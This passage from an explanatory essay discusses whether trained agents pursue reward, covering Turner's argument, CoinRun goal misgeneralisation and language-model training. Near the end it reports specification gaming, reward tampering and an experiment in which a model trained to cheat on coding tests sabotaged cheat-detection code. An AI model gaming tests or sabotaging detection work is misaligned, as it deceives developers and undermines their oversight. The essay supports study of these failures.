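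Cannell considers the choice of measure a detail, because humans have not gone extinct, which would be a failure by any measure. Birth rates are also inconclusive. One commenter puts the world average at 2.3 children per woman, just above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, while many rich countries are below that level. Groups that have more children will make up a larger share of later generations, so selection may eventually produce people who want larger families.

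Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, also finds humans surprisingly well aligned with selection, if selection means whatever favours things that continue to exist. A reply to her essay explains that this is little comfort because it supports the prediction that AI systems will be good at surviving, while developers want systems that do what people intend. Cannell's large numbers have the same limitation. A species can multiply while its members pursue many different goals, and a company could sell millions of copies of a system that doesn't do what its developers wanted.

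### Do learners aim at reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that a reinforcement learner wants reward, which would leave only the question of whether the reward is the right one. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

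Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, such as PPO, the algorithm in Metoyer's experiments. The rat with a single policy weight illustrates the claim. Reward for going right changes the weight, but the rat never predicts reward or compares amounts of it. If learning stops and the reward disappears, the rat will keep turning right.

The rat in the corridor is different because it compares the reward that each plan would bring. If it could see a button that gave a larger reward than food, it would press the button. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a similar objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's and Gwern's claims can both be true because they concern different algorithms. People plan at least some of the time, so Turner's argument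 doesn't apply to them directly. However, Byrnes's refusal of cocaine shows that a planner can also want things other than its reward signal.

### What trained agents do

Experiments on trained agents can separate the second gap from the first by using a correct reward and checking what the agent learned from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) did this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

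More training levels would not necessarily have helped. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and still classed the result as goal misgeneralisation. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so the agent had no evidence that the goal was the coin rather than the end of the level.

A small change in the variety of coin positions during training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents made the mistake less often as more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and agents trained this way could find coins anywhere. The paper also reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving reward information there.

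These experiments demonstrate the second gap, since the reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. They don't show that the agent had a goal in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues mean. An agent that searched for ways to reach the end of the level would behave like this, but so would one that had learned a habit of moving right and jumping over things. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour suggests from the one it actually uses to choose its actions, and scores in a game reveal only the first.

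### Language models

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and reinforcement learning usually comes later. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that pretraining is a crude, practical substitute for evolution, because it gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning. But he also warned against treating the models as animals, since they are trained to imitate what people have written.

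Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, was more sceptical when he spoke to Patel that September. He doubted that pretraining provides a proper basis for learning from experience, because a model that predicts text has no goal that defines which actions are good.

Pretraining resembles evolution in supplying abilities before reinforcement begins. Unlike a newborn rat, which likes sweetness and has no concept of reward, a pretrained model has no comparable innate liking but has learned about people's goals and about reward from text. Turner's rat could not have learned to seek reward as such, because it had no representation of reward for training to strengthen, but a language model may already have one when reinforcement begins.

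So far, models seem to exploit badly written rewards much more readily than they seek the reward signal. A model rewarded for passing tests may write a program that contains the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this specification gaming. It is a failure at the first gap, because the tests reward something the developers did not want. Reward tampering, in which a model changes its own reward, is rarer. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This result fits Turner's view, although a model could leave its reward function alone for many reasons.

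Learning to cheat can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations outside its training. When they asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials.

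MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the cheating were the same in both cases, so neither could explain the difference in what the model learned. Human evolution gives a reason to look for gaps between a training score and a learner's goals, but no one could have predicted from it that a sentence in the instructions would help close one.
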